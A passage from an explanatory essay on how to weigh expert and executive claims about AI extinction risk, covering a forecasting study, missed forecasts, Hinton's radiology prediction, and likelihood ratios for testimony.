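The remaining disagreement was mostly about the longer term. The sceptics expected powerful AI to arrive later, and they expected people to notice problems and respond. They also thought that a claim as unusual as human extinction needed very strong evidence. The worried group thought that creating something more intelligent than humans was dangerous by default, and that the burden of proof lay with anyone who said otherwise. The two sides were much closer on the wider question of whether AI would cause extinction, a major fall in population or widespread misery in the next thousand years. The sceptics put the chance at 30% and the worried group at 40%.

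Biased reading could still have played a part, since people who explain away every opposing argument would also have failed to change their estimates. But the result doesn't require it. Suppose some new event is ten times as likely if AI will cause a catastrophe as if it won't, and both groups interpret it correctly. The worried group should go from 20% to 71%, and the sceptics from 0.12% to 1.2%. The gap would grow from 20 points to 70 without any bias, because the groups started so far apart. Someone who saw only their reactions might accuse the worried group of panic and the sceptics of denial.

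The study was small, and the organisers chose participants because they disagreed, so its results don't show how common either view is. It also compared AI experts with general forecasters, who differ in more than their opinions. Perhaps the experts saw dangers that outsiders missed, or perhaps people who fear AI are more likely to become experts in its risks.

### Forecasts that went wrong

A record of accurate predictions would be a better reason to trust one side than its apparent sincerity. The same institute ran a larger tournament in 2022 and in 2025 checked the forecasts whose deadlines had passed. Superforecasters gave AI a 2.3% chance of reaching a gold-medal score at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025, and experts gave it 8.6%. AI systems reached that score in July 2025. Both groups also underestimated progress on several other AI tests, and the superforecasters were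 further off.

They made the opposite mistake about clean energy, expecting cheaper green hydrogen and far more removal of carbon dioxide from the air than actually occurred. The institute found no strong relationship between how accurate people were on these short-term questions and how much they feared extinction. The sceptics' mistakes about mathematics are a reason to doubt forecasts of slow AI progress, but a system that can win mathematics medals won't necessarily escape control.

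Hinton's best-known mistake was to expect too much of AI. In 2016 he said people should stop training radiologists because AI would outperform them within five years, though he allowed it might take ten. Hospitals still employ radiologists and train new ones. Hinton has since said he was thinking only of reading images, and that he was wrong about the timing but not the direction. Huang has cited the forecast as a reason to ignore Hinton's warnings about extinction.

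In *Fool's Expertise* (2026), on his blog The Observation Deck, the software engineer Bryan Cantrill argues that Hinton understood neural networks but not what radiologists do, which includes much more than reading images. Similarly, an AI expert who says that AI could kill everyone with a pathogen is making a claim about biology. Catastrophes usually involve a long chain of causes from several fields, which is why American air-crash investigators work in teams of different specialists. Cantrill recommends a report on extinction by the research organisation RAND, whose authors consulted 11 experts, including specialists in nuclear weapons, biotechnology and climate change, and deliberately left out AI experts.

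This is a good objection to treating Hinton's 10% as an expert measurement. But the RAND researchers asked what abilities an AI would need to cause extinction, and left out AI experts because they didn't want to predict how AI would develop. A biologist can explain why making a pathogen is hard for a person, but may not know whether it will be hard for an AI system in 2035. The researchers also did not rule out extinction. Estimating the risk requires judging each step that could lead to extinction, and no single profession has the expertise to judge them all.

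Cantrill's rule also applies to people who say there is no danger. Huang knows a lot about chips, but that doesn't make him an authority on pathogens or on how AI systems acquire goals. The rule applies to Cantrill too, since he is a software engineer writing about nuclear weapons. If an argument for safety depends on what biologists think, it is better to ask them.

### Weighing an interested witness

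Most people can't check these arguments for themselves, so they have to decide how much to trust the people making them. The likelihood ratio applies to testimony as it does to silence.

Suppose an executive would call a product safe with probability 0.95 if it were safe and 0.90 if it weren't. The statement multiplies the odds that the product is safe by

0.95 / 0.90 ≈ 1.06

A listener who started at 50% should now be 51% sure, so the statement is very weak evidence. But if the same executive admits that the product is unsafe, the odds that it is unsafe double (0.10/0.05), for the same reason that the division head's rare warnings were strong evidence.

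A warning needs one more step, since it depends on what the speaker believes and whether they are willing to speak. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that a well-informed insider would come to believe in a danger 60% of the time if it were real and 30% of the time if it weren't. Now take a chief executive whose warning makes the product sound powerful and helps to sell it. If 90% of executives who believed in the danger would issue the warning, and so would 60% of those who didn't, the probability of hearing it is

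- 0.6 × 0.9 + 0.4 × 0.6 = 0.78 if the danger is real
- 0.3 × 0.9 + 0.7 × 0.6 = 0.69 if it isn't

The ratio is only 1.13. By contrast, consider an employee who must give up valuable equity to speak, as Kokotajlo apparently did. Perhaps 10% of those who believed in the danger would do this, but only one in a thousand of those who didn't. The same calculation gives a ratio of 1.97. The table shows what each statement should do to a listener who starts with a 10% belief in the danger:

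| Statement | Likelihood ratio for danger | Belief afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| Executive says the product is safe | 0.95 | 9.5% |
| Executive warns, and the warning helps sales | 1.13 | 11% |
| Employee gives up equity to warn | 1.97 | 18% |
| Executive admits the product is unsafe, against their interest | 2 | 18% |

The employee's sacrifice is much better evidence than the helpful warning, but no sacrifice could raise the ratio above 2. Giving up money can show that someone sincerely believes in the danger, but not that the belief is correct. People have given up far more than equity for false beliefs, and in this example, when the danger isn't real, insiders still believe in it 30% of the time.

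The employee's ratio also assumes we were watching that particular person. In a company with thousands of staff, somebody will probably resign in alarm whether or not the danger is real, and reporters will write about whoever does. We would learn more from the share of staff who leave for that reason than from one resignation.

The numbers for the chief executive's warning are the hardest to estimate, because it isn't obvious what Amodei gains from it. His warnings may make Anthropic's models sound impressive and protect its lead, but they may also frighten investors and invite laws that limit its products. If the warning hurts Anthropic overall, an executive would be less likely to give it without believing it, so it deserves more weight than it has in the table. Huang's interest is easier to see. Nvidia would gain from continued rapid development whether or not it was dangerous, so his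 assurance should do very little to change a listener's mind.

That doesn't make Huang wrong. At worst, a biased witness's statement has a likelihood ratio of 1, so it isn't evidence either way. Counting Nvidia's profits as evidence that AI is dangerous assumes that Huang would be more likely to call AI safe if it were dangerous than if it were safe. The same applies to treating Anthropic's share sale as proof that AI is harmless.

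A speaker's possible bias is also no reason to dismiss an argument that other people can check. Huang says labs should be able to contain their agents. Engineers can test whether they can, and Nvidia's chip sales won't affect the result. Amodei fears that a swarm of agents is becoming more capable, and outside evaluators can study whether it is without deciding whether he wrote his essay to help Anthropic go public.
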